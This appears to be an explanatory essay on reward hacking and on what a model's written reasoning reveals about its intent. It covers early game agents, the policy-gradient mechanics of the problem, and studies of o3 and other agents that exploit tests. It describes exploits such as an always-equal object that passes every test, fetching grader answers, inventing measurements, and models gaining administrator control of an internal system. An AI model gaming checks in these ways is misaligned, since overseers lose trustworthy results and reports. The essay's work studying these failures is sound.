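# Knowing and blind reward hacking: what a model's written reasoning shows about its intent

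## Rewards, exploits and written reasoning

Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is scoring well on a measure in a way its designer did not want. It can happen wherever people train or judge a machine by a number that stands in for something harder to measure. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists common examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing tests for working code.

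Reward hacking is older than language models. One early game-playing agent steered a boat in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. This was blind exploitation, because the agent had no representation of designer intent, meaning what the people who set the task wanted done. In knowing exploitation, an agent represents that intent and recognizes that its action departs from it. A present-day language model can describe what its designers wanted, write that a shortcut is cheating, and then take the shortcut. Much of the evidence for knowing exploitation is text of this sort, so its strength depends on what such text can prove.

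### The score and the task

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, something assigns the result a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The policy starts out random and, over many episodes, shifts toward heating the room when it is cold. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, so the designer's intentions affect the search only through the reward.

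The grader is whatever assigns the score. It may be a test suite, some other program, or another model.

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the grader runs the function on five lists and compares each output with the right answer. A program that sorts the lists passes, but so does one that stores the five right answers and returns them, even though it fails on every other list. A more blatant exploit uses a feature of Python that lets an object define what counts as equal to it. Instead of a list, the program returns an object that is "equal" to everything, so it passes every comparison without sorting anything.

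Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained open models, mainly one with 14 billion parameters, on programming problems where this trick and two others would work. The proxy reward, R, was the fraction of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite with the loopholes left open. The gold reward, R*, was the fraction it passed in the complete suite. Training used R alone. A program counted as a hack if R was at least 0.8 and R* was below 0.1. The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, but the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12, by which time nearly two thirds of the programs were hacks. The researchers left the loopholes open on purpose, so these results show how far the two scores can diverge, but not how often hacking arises in ordinary training.

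Reward hacking does not require reinforcement learning. Rogero also counts a pneumonia classifier that learned from labeled X-rays to recognize which hospitals had many pneumonia cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The classifier was not cheating in the way a student cheats on a test.

### How a language model is made

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of human text. That text is full of exams, rules, loopholes and people who get caught. Unlike the boat agent, a model that predicts it well therefore has material for describing what a task-setter wants and what cheating is.

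Training on human preferences comes next. In the recipe that was standard around the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert describes it, developers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. They then collected comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally they ran reinforcement learning with the reward model as grader. The quantity to maximize was

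expected reward − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy near its starting point. Developers include the penalty because a policy that chases a learned reward too far starts to exploit the reward model's errors. So this stage has reward hacking of its own, aimed at an imitation of human judgment.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning comes next, and it rewards the final result, not the way the model reached it. The model works on problems whose answers a rule or program can check, such as those in mathematics or code. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early and well-documented reasoning model, the reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had found such models susceptible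 to reward hacking in large-scale training. Fixed rules prevent the policy from exploiting a learned reward model, but it can still exploit flaws in the tests, as the sorting example shows.

In practice, the order is less tidy than described here. DeepSeek-R1 went through its main round of outcome-based training and then a last round that mixed checkable rewards with preference rewards. Lambert describes more recent recipes in which developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. He also reports that the computing power used for reinforcement learning has grown rapidly. The open model Tülu 3 was trained on only about 10,000 prompts at this stage, whereas DeepSeek ran it "until convergence".

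These stages can teach a model conflicting lessons. Preference training favors answers that disavow cheating, while outcome-based training favors whatever passes. On coding tasks, the lesson from outcome-based training may win. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organization that tests frontier models, suggests that METR's test environments probably resemble those where models train for high scores more than those where they train to follow instructions.

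### The chain of thought and its readers

The chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers or acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why a model would depend on it. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers, from bottom to top. A result computed near the top can return to the lower layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back. The text therefore serves as working memory, and any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through it.

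That argument applies to hard problems. On easier ones, a model may write out its reasoning merely from habit, and it can leave things out. An exploit as short as the always-equal object may need very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on a hard problem, the visible reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

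A model's written reasoning is interesting as evidence because pure outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't score it. The only training pressure on the reasoning is to help produce a correct answer, so it can contain things that training has removed from the answers, including an intention to misbehave. However, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the reasoning too.

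A monitor is a person or model that reads an agent's reasoning or actions to flag misbehavior. It differs from a grader because its flags need not change any score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) counts monitors as graders, because a model might try to satisfy either. Keeping the two terms separate makes it easier to ask what happens when a developer feeds the monitor's flags back into the reward.

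Few people outside the developers can read the raw reasoning of the leading commercial models. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for programmers who use its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users get a summary written by a different model, and on many models they get nothing unless they ask for it. Users of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also see only summaries, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. But anyone can download the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives programmers conventions for passing on the raw text.

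Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a model's reasoning by arrangement. METR wrote a classifier that looks for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it over 2,752 of METR's own past queries to o3. OpenAI then sent METR 25 cases, the 15 with the highest scores and 10 drawn at random from the rest. A summary is weaker evidence than a raw trace because another model has already filtered the reasoning.

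### Four things "the model knew" can mean

Someone who reports that a model knew it was cheating may be making any of these claims:

- The model can describe the designer's intent when somebody asks.
- The model recognized, at the time, that its action conflicted with that intent.
- That recognition, or a belief about the grader, influenced what the model did.
- The model has a lasting disposition to act this way.

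None of them follows automatically from the one before, and they call for different evidence.

Asking a model questions is enough to show that it can describe the intent behind a task. Beigi and colleagues gave a model a task and a finished program, without the test results or the original reasoning, and asked whether the program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how. METR similarly asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its plan matched the user's intention. Good answers don't show whether the model considered the intent while it was working, since the question itself may have prompted the thought.

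Showing that the model recognized the conflict at the time requires a record from the episode itself. This is usually verbalized awareness, a statement in the model's own text that an action is unintended, a cheat or a hack. The action alone is not enough, as an example from Beigi and colleagues shows. At three points in training, their model used the same exploit, the always-equal object, on the same sorting task. In its reasoning at the earliest point, the model treated the trick as a proper way of matching the target. Later it wrote that it was unsure whether this counted. Later still it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests anyway.

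A chain of thought that doesn't mention an exploit is harder to interpret. AI judges compared the model's chain of thought with its answers to direct questions, and about a third of the recognition of exploits in the answers was missing from the chain of thought. Beigi and colleagues take this as a sign that written reasoning understates what happens inside the model. It may, but the questions came afterwards, so some of the gap could be knowledge the model didn't use until it was asked. Their readings of the model's activations do not resolve this, because they took them while the model was assessing a finished program rather than writing one.

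To show that a model's recognition or belief influences its behavior, researchers must change that recognition or belief and see whether the behavior changes. A high score doesn't prove this influence, since a model can reliably do what earns reward without representing reward at all. Højmark and colleagues argue that written reasoning is not enough either. A model can act on a belief it never writes down, and what it does write often does not clearly match what it does.

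Their own method is to fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite style; in the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. If each copy writes in the style it believes the grader prefers, its belief about the grader partly determines its choice of style. The documents give users the opposite preference because a model that learned only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers avoid stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or take it for a test.

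Other interventions act on the reasoning more directly. Korbak and colleagues mention altering the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the written reasoning may have little effect on the answer. Beigi and colleagues edited the model's activations to remove the directions associated with judging correctness, predicting the tests and finding exploits. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy hardly changed. Because they removed all three together, we cannot tell whether the model's recognition that it was failing the task mattered, or only its prediction that the tests would pass. The distinction matters for intent because a model might write that a trick is cheating and still be steered entirely by the expectation that the trick will score.

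A lasting disposition takes the most evidence to establish, because the behavior has to recur across tasks, prompts and settings, including some unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues measure the pursuit of a grader's approval over a specified range of inputs rather than treating it as an all-or-nothing trait, since a model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. METR's figures for o3 also vary by task, with cheating more than 43 times as common on one suite as on another. Whether a habit of exploiting tests spreads into broader bad behavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment, is a separate question.

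Good behavior also doesn't show that a disposition to hack has gone. Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the gold reward for 80 training steps, and its hack rate dropped from 40 percent to 3 percent. When they restored the faulty tests, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 originally. Something the model had learned survived the correction, but it may have been only a memory of how the exploit worked.

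Evaluations have one advantage as evidence about dispositions because, as METR points out, a model receives no training reward for its score. METR takes cheating on them as a sign of habits that were rewarded in training and carried over to tasks that presumably look similar. Alternatively, the model may mistake the evaluation for an occasion when a grader's approval counts; Højmark and colleagues note that models do make mistakes about whether a grader is present. A task that looks like a training exercise but that the model believes nobody will grade should distinguish the two explanations. The cheating should continue there if it is a habit and stop if it depends on a belief about the grader.

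## How agents with no concept of intent exploit a reward

### The first cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat that never finished its race in the game CoastRunners. Most people understand the goal of the game as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

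The boat agent played through a platform that OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) had introduced earlier that month. Agents there saw a screen's pixels and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. If a game displayed its score, a separate program could read the number off the screen and send it to the agent as reward. Agents usually started from scratch. In OpenAI's description, they would "twitch randomly" through tens of millions of trials and learn to repeat whatever happened to earn reward. The boat agent learned to stay in an isolated lagoon, turning in a wide circle and knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

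The simulated hand came six months later, when researchers tried to avoid this kind of mistake by replacing hand-written rewards with human judgment. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes agents trained without access to the task's own reward function. People compared short video clips of an agent's behavior, and their choices trained a reward model that graded the agent. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an agent that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI did not specify what the agent observed, but the evaluators had only the video, in which depth was hard to judge. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

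Other agents exploited bugs. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had by then collected around 60 cases of reward hacking. In one, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They think the robot's behavior exposed the designer's wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. They do not report the robot's observations or its exact score.

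A bug in the Atari game Q*bert is better documented. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) gave their agents four recent frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and scored the agents on game points. One agent found a way of jumping between platforms that made them blink and earned nearly a million points. The agent averaged about 263,000 points over 30 test games, with a spread of 433,000, so it probably triggered the bug in only some of them. Two other training runs with the same method averaged about 17,000 and 5,000 points.

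That method was an evolution strategy, which scores whole networks rather than individual actions. In each round, the researchers added random noise to the network's 1.7 million parameters to make 798 variants, let each variant play, and combined the 50 best scorers into the next network. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes about surprising results from related programs, gathered from researchers who breed digital organisms. In one group of anecdotes, evolved programs exploited bugs that nobody had known about, even though evolution, as Lehman and colleagues note, has no foresight or intention.

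### What the training update contains

OpenAI did not name the algorithm that trained the boat. The policy gradient is a standard choice for such agents, and its relatives train language models. After an episode, it changes the policy's parameters, θ, once for each action a that the agent took in a situation s:

Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here πθ(a | s) is the probability the policy gave the action, and the last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. G is the return, the total reward the episode earned, and b is the average return. The step size α is a small constant. Each sampled action therefore becomes more likely in proportion to how far its return exceeded the average, and less likely if its return was below the average.

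The formula comes from differentiating the expected return with respect to the parameters θ. The expected return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the sum is the average of G · ∇θ log p, which a program can estimate by playing some episodes. An episode's probability is the product of the probabilities of the game's responses and the policy's choices. Only the policy's probabilities depend on θ, so the game's rules drop out of the gradient, and the agent can improve without any model of the game. Subtracting b leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to one, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

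No term in the update refers to what the designer intended or to whether the agent is aware of anything.

In an invented race, episodes last up to 100 steps. Finishing earns a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Circling earns 10 every 5 steps, so an agent that circles throughout collects 200. If the policy circles in a tenth of its episodes and finishes in the rest, its average return is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 100 = 110. Training then makes the actions that led to circling more likely, because circling returns 90 more than the average, and makes the actions that led to finishing less likely, because finishing returns 10 less.

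| Share of episodes spent circling | Average return | Circling, relative to average | Finishing, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | never sampled | 0 |
| 10% | 110 | +90 | −10 |
| 50% | 150 | +50 | −50 |
| 90% | 190 | +10 | −90 |

By the time the boat circles in nine episodes out of ten, the update strongly penalizes finishing the race. If circling earned 4 points at a time instead of 10, the boat would get only 80 points by circling and would learn to race instead, though it would know no more about racing than before.

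In the top row of the table, the policy never enters the lagoon and gets 100 every time. Its return never differs from the average, so nothing moves it toward circling.

### A definition with no mental terms

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when a proxy reward is open to this kind of failure. Take two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under each. The two are hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

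J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, changing the policy can raise one return while lowering the other. In the invented race, let J₁ be points and J₂ be 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. Switching from finishing to circling raises J₁ from 100 to 200 and lowers J₂ from 1 to 0. The definition compares only returns, not agents' beliefs, so it applies equally to a boat, an evolved program and a language model.

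The example of a cleaning robot shows how easily a reasonable proxy fails. The robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the robot gets points only for the attic, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would rather have the other two clean. If it gets points for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it uncleaned, with nothing in between.

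That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. The proxy gives 0.9 to a robot that cleans only the attic, nine times out of ten, and 0 to one that always cleans only the kitchen, while the owner's values give them 0.9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions that each distinguish between at least some policies are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Policies trained by policy gradient choose at random among actions, so the result covers them.

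When the set of policies is finite, a safe and informative proxy usually exists. Skalse and colleagues stated that one always does, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies, plotted by how often they visit each state and action, must not all lie on one line. Two policies always do, for example, and a proxy can only match the true reward's ranking of them, reverse it, which makes the proxy hackable, or rank them equally, which makes it uninformative.

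A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad change of policy exists, even though training may never find it. The definition is also symmetric, so it includes harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues observe that an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle earn a low dishwashing score while solving climate change. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

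*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts with a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Like the stricter definition, this one doesn't refer to mental states. It is closer to what people mean when they complain about the boat, which raced worse than an ordinary player.

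### What the agent represents

An agent like the boat represents, at most, expected reward. Some game-playing agents do so explicitly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that a deep Q-network estimates a value for every action available in the current situation, then takes the one with the highest value. A policy-gradient agent may not represent even expected reward, since it needs only a network that turns pixels into action probabilities.

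Agents can also learn something narrower than reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right.

Cheating involves a difference between what earns points and what somebody wanted, and the boat agent had information only about the points. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this separation into a set of small test environments. In each one, the agent receives a reward, while a second function, hidden from the agent, measures whether it behaves as intended. Changing the hidden function would change how the researchers judge the agent without changing how the agent behaves. If OpenAI had wanted a boat that patrols a lagoon, the same game and points would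 have produced the same boat, and nobody would have called its behavior reward hacking.

In OpenAI's work on human feedback, people changed what counted as good play in the driving game Enduro. A player scores by passing other cars, but the researchers used feedback to train an agent that stayed level with them. This was exactly what the evaluators wanted, even though it is poor driving by the game's score. Krakovna and colleagues make a related point about Atari games. When a researcher is testing a learning algorithm, an agent that finds a loophole has succeeded, because the aim is to see how well the algorithm can maximize the score.

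The hand is a harder case because its reward came from a model of human approval. Even so, that doesn't show that the agent understood what people wanted and set out to fool them. The reward model learned which clips people chose, not why they chose them. A hand holding an object and a hand hovering in front of it could look alike on video and receive the same approval. The agent may well have had information that distinguished touching the object from not touching it, but nothing in its training marked one as wanted and the other as fake.

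A complicated exploit also doesn't imply that the agent understands what it is doing. The agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) played hide-and-seek with no direct reward for touching objects. After 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to drag a box to the ramps that the hiders had locked away, climb a ramp onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. A person who did this would probably have planned it, but the seekers learned it through competition and a very large number of attempts.

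METR contrasts the boat, which had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented, with language models that can describe the intended task. They can differ in this way even with the same kind of training.

### From joystick moves to reasoning tokens

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and each action is the next token. Let x be the prompt and y₁, y₂, and so on the tokens the model writes. If the grader gives the finished attempt a reward R, the update becomes

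Δθ = α · (R − b) · Σt ∇θ log πθ(yt | x, y<t),

where y<t stands for all the tokens before yt. The sum runs over the whole attempt, so it includes the chain of thought as well as the answer. If the model writes that the tests check only five lists, decides to store the five answers and then passes, the update makes that reasoning more likely along with the code.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem that is too hard for it. Eight are honest and fail, for a reward of 0. Two exploit the tests and pass, for a reward of 1. Training subtracts the average reward, 0.2, from each attempt's reward. Every token in the exploiting attempts therefore gets +0.8, which makes it more likely, and every token in the honest attempts gets −0.2, which makes it less likely. On an easy problem where honest attempts pass too, all ten get the same reward, so training favors neither kind. In this simple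 setting, training reinforces exploits mainly on problems where honest attempts fail.

The update does not separate the tokens that produced the pass from the rest. Over many attempts, it raises the probability of words uncorrelated with the score about as often as it lowers it, so the effects roughly cancel. But words that regularly accompany a high score become more common even if they contribute nothing to it. A model that tends to write "this is a hack" just before a successful hack could therefore become more likely to write the phrase. Outcome-based training doesn't discourage this, though a penalty on the reasoning text would.

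Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the effect of such training on finished models. They tested four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings with an exploit available. In one setting, a file that should contain a task is empty, and the code checks only the answer's format, so a made-up answer in the right format scores.

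The later model exploited its instructions more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The smallest increase came from the least clean comparison, least clean because the earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning. Averaged across models, the exploit rate rose by 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the emphasis on mathematics and code in these models' training.

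These results are consistent with training reinforcing exploits, but they do not rule out other explanations. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything, so part of the increase may come from greater general ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also suggest that models might exploit more by generalizing from harmless reasoning, without having practiced similar exploits in training.

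A language model can also exploit a reward without reasoning about it. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to always mark difficult tests to be skipped. The model could have this habit and still be excellent at explaining why skipping tests is wrong. Rogero recounts another case, which OpenAI explained in April 2026. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and their outputs were used to train newer models, which then mentioned goblins excessively too. The models knew what goblins were, but the feedback loop did not require them to know that mentioning goblins raised their scores.

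### What training selects

These mechanics support the more general argument that training selects whatever scores well, regardless of the model's character. Suppose four models face a programming problem that is too hard for them, and each can return the object that is "equal" to everything. The first mistakes this trick for a legitimate solution. The second recognizes it as cheating and doesn't care. The third has goals of its own and uses the trick because a low score might lead training to change those goals. These three pass. The fourth notices the trick but refuses to use it, attempts the real problem and fails. The grader checks only the programs, so the update rewards the first three models and not the fourth.

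METR concludes that training with exploitable rewards could favor misaligned models, because models that share their developers' aims are unlikely to reward hack, while misaligned models may do so out of habit or to protect their objectives. Developers usually train only one model, so the selection is among the lines of reasoning it produces on different attempts, and the update makes the successful ones more common.

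Rogero considers it "almost tautologically true" that successful hacking in training strengthens the tendency to hack. That is true by definition only for exploits that raise the training score. He also describes OpenAI models that exploited an internal software-management system for more than two months during training, at first to pass messages and later with administrator control. OpenAI found out when the system crashed in early July 2026, patched the holes and continued training. Days later, the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero presents this as training that reinforced the models' tendency to look for exploits together. He may be right, but only if the messages and extra access raised the models' scores, which the sequence of events does not establish.

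As the invented race showed, the update can only strengthen what the model tries. An exploit that appears in one attempt per million has about a 1 percent chance of turning up in 10,000 attempts, while one that appears in one attempt per hundred will turn up about 100 times, giving training many chances to strengthen it. What an agent learns therefore depends heavily on what it already tends to do when training starts.

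On some browser tasks, random exploration rarely reached any reward, and OpenAI's early agents succeeded only after learning to imitate human demonstrations. OpenAI proposed demonstrations as a remedy for the boat as well, since nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to finish the race. An agent that begins by imitating those players would seldom visit the lagoon. If it ever did circle there, it could still learn to keep circling, because that would earn more points than racing.

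Pretraining gives a language model a starting point of this kind, drawn from a much wider range of human behavior. Its training text includes many honest programs, but also programs that special-case their tests, explanations of how to do it, and complaints about the practice. The model therefore begins with some chance of writing either kind of program, and doesn't have to discover the exploit through random actions. A model that has already learned an exploit also returns to it quickly, as happened when Beigi and colleagues restored their faulty tests.

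Pretraining also affects what kind of thinking leads to the exploit. A model might use the always-equal object because it misunderstands the task, because it believes passing is all the user wants, or because it explicitly decides to cheat. The grader gives the same reward in each case, but the gradients differ because each update strengthens the computations that made that attempt likely. Two models can therefore earn identical scores with identical exploits and still have different dispositions after training.

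## Evidence that language models recognize their exploits

### METR's study of o3

METR published its study of reward hacking in June 2025. Its main example was o3, then a leading OpenAI reasoning model, which disavowed cheating when asked but cheated anyway. Although o3 is now old, later benchmarks of reward hacking often cite the study.

METR was measuring how well models could do software development and AI research on their own. On HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, o3 reward hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, it did so in about 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times as often, and on one task it eventually hacked in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the idea. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may have been harder, or that the different software around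 the model may have mattered.

The true rates may be considerably higher, because each of METR's detection methods can miss hacks. For RE-Bench, METR read the transcripts of runs with implausibly high scores. For HCAST, a monitor model flagged suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on an older model's runs, both caught two hacks, the monitor alone caught two more, and the score check alone caught one more.

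To find out whether o3 knew what it was doing, METR asked it whether one of its plans, which was to fetch the grader's answer instead of computing its own, adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its exploit was what the user intended. METR suggests that models may see certain tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, especially cybersecurity tasks, where the model is already supposed to hack something.

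METR also tried telling o3 not to hack. It added four instructions to the prompt of one optimization task, ran o3 20 times with each wording, and counted how often the model's first response described a plan to hack. The rate was 80 percent with the original prompt and between 70 and 95 percent with the additions, which included requests to solve the task the intended way and not to cheat. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to hack in 14 of 20 runs, but METR expected the model to find the scenario obviously contrived. With 20 runs per wording, differences of this size could easily be chance. But o3 planned to hack in most runs under every wording, so the lack of an instruction against hacking is unlikely to be the only reason it hacked on this task.

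People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who hacked in the way the models did. This suggests that the instructions were clear enough, at least to people. But people also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

### What counts as awareness

Later studies measured awareness, and their results depend heavily on what the researchers counted. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven AI agents small machine-learning problems. Each agent wrote a program to predict a column of a table and tried to improve the program's score on a public test set. The researchers had planted a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on a hidden test set. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training and the public test data, so a program could look up a user's earlier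 results instead of learning anything that would apply to a new user.

Two AI judges agreed that 681 of 1,258 runs were reward hacking. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read what the agent had written in each of the 681 runs and put it in one of these categories:

| What the agent's writing showed | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Called the method invalid, leaky or otherwise questionable | 113 | 16.6% |
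| Identified the shortcut but presented it as a success | 291 | 42.7% |
| Mentioned only overfitting or generalization in general | 225 | 33.0% |
| Showed no evident awareness | 46 | 6.8% |
| Contained no usable text | 6 | 0.9% |

The top three rows of the table together show some awareness in 92.4 percent of runs. Without the row for general remarks about overfitting, which are routine in machine learning, the figure falls to 59.3 percent. In these runs, the agent named the shortcut or questioned its validity. Only the top row, with 16.6 percent of runs, comes close to showing knowing exploitation. Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents frequently submitted exploits they recognized as invalid, but their table supports this for about one in six hacking runs.

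The agents that presented the shortcut as a success may have been knowingly gaming the test, or they may have thought they were doing well. Of the 681 hacking runs, 640 came from two tasks in which the shortcut was a lookup in the training data. In half of all the runs in the study, the agent was told to get the best score without using the public test answers, but the instructions did not mention lookups or require the result to carry over to new data. An experienced data scientist would see that the resulting score was misleading, but a contestant trying to climb a leaderboard might use the lookup without feeling dishonest. The judges were also told to count a run as hacking if ordinary optimization had inflated its score, so the label does not imply intent.

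Agents also wrote differently about the same shortcuts. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9 percent of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 percent. Sonnet may have recognized the problem more often, or it may just write more cautious reports. The classifications are also somewhat noisy. In 28 of 675 cases, the category Gemini assigned did not match its explanation, and Prasad and colleagues report human checks of the hacking labels but not of the awareness labels.

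In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step data and programming tasks that they could solve honestly, and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 percent. Among models with visible reasoning, 72 percent of episodes with an exploit included an explicit rationale for it. The models typically described the exploit as efficient or practical, and Thaman takes this as a sign that many of them regard exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

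That is plausible for some of the examples. A model that had to search a huge log noticed a folder that probably held a precomputed index, and reasoned that checking it first would be quicker, as a new employee might. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's behavior is harder to excuse because it invented measurements instead of taking them. It read the program that would check its submission, worked out that the checker only verified that certain numbers were present, and made up plausible ones, citing "time constraints". Yet even this reasoning did not call the plan cheating, so the 72 percent measures how often models gave a reason for an exploit, not how often they recognized it as one.

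The measured rate of cheating also depends on how researchers define it. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, which found that 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4 percent) relied on finding published solutions or overwriting tests. *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts, and it flags any web search that names the challenge or event, even if the agent finds no solution. The wording of the query thus serves as evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

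### Spontaneous statements

To find out whether models recognize their exploits, researchers have examined what models write unprompted, how they answer questions afterwards, whether they repeat an exploit, and how they respond when someone forbids it.

Unprompted statements have the advantage that nobody has suggested cheating to the model. METR read the chains of thought that its classifier had flagged in o3's past runs and found much the same reasoning about exploits as in the model's visible output. The chains of thought were in terse, often ungrammatical English.

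Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, collected similar statements from models playing text games. The models could browse a simulated file system in which the researchers had planted solution files, bugs in the game's code and, in two-player games, ways to read or change the opponent's instructions. Because the researchers knew where the exploits were, a program could detect when a model used one, without a human or AI judge. On the full benchmark, 12 models used an exploit in an average of 17.2 percent of trajectories, each made up of three games in a row.

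Roth and colleagues argue that much of this exploitation was deliberate. They show reasoning in which models acknowledge the rules before breaking them and set aside legitimate ways of playing. In a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, o3 wrote that it could "cheat" by temporarily ignoring the rules. These are selected examples, so they show that models sometimes write such things, but not how often.

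One of the examples also supports a more innocent reading. In a word-guessing game, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a bug that would reveal letters of the secret word, but decided not to use it because that would break the rules of the game. It then looked for where the game stored the word. Gemini had been told that it had access to the user's files and should use the tools to interact with them, but not that any file was off limits. It may have thought that the rules covered only its guesses. Roth and colleagues left this ambiguity in deliberately, because real instructions do not list every forbidden action either. They accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

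Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the expectation of honest work clearer in *CheatBench*, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety that covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, creative writing and protein design. Most tasks contain a clue that leads to something the agent should not use, such as another candidate's answer. Following the clue to the answer counts as cheating, but just finding the clue does not. Overall cheating scores for nine current agents ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47 percent.

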